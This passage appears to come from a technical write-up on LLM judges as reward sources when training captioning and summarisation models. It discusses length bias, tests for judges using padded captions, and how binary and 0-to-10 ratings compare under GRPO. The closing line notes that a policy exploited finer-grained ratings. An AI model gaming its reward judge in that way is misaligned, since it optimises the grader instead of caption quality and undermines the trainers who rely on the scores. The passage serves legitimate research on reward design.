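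A designer can test the judge before training by giving it three versions of each caption: the original, a padded copy with no new information, and a copy with some true details removed. The judge should prefer the original to both copies. After training, comparing captions of similar length helps show whether a gain comes from better content. Reporting the average length is also useful, but it doesn't show whether longer captions contain more detail or just padding.

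Another option is to change the source of the reward. *RLearner-LLM* (2026) cites evidence that DPO tends to favour longer explanations even when they are no better, and builds its preference pairs partly from entailment scores to reduce this bias. For captions and summaries, that could create the opposite bias, because entailment rewards often favour short texts.

The judge's answer format also affects training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judges that answered true or false with judges that gave ratings from 0 to 10, with the rest of the training unchanged. Ratings produced fewer ties, so GRPO had more differences to learn from, and they gave better results in 10 of 16 comparisons. Seven of those 10 were among the eight comparisons that used GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, and only three were among the other eight.

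Finer ratings can also give a policy more to exploit, as the 0-to-10 grade did in the work on Binary RAR.
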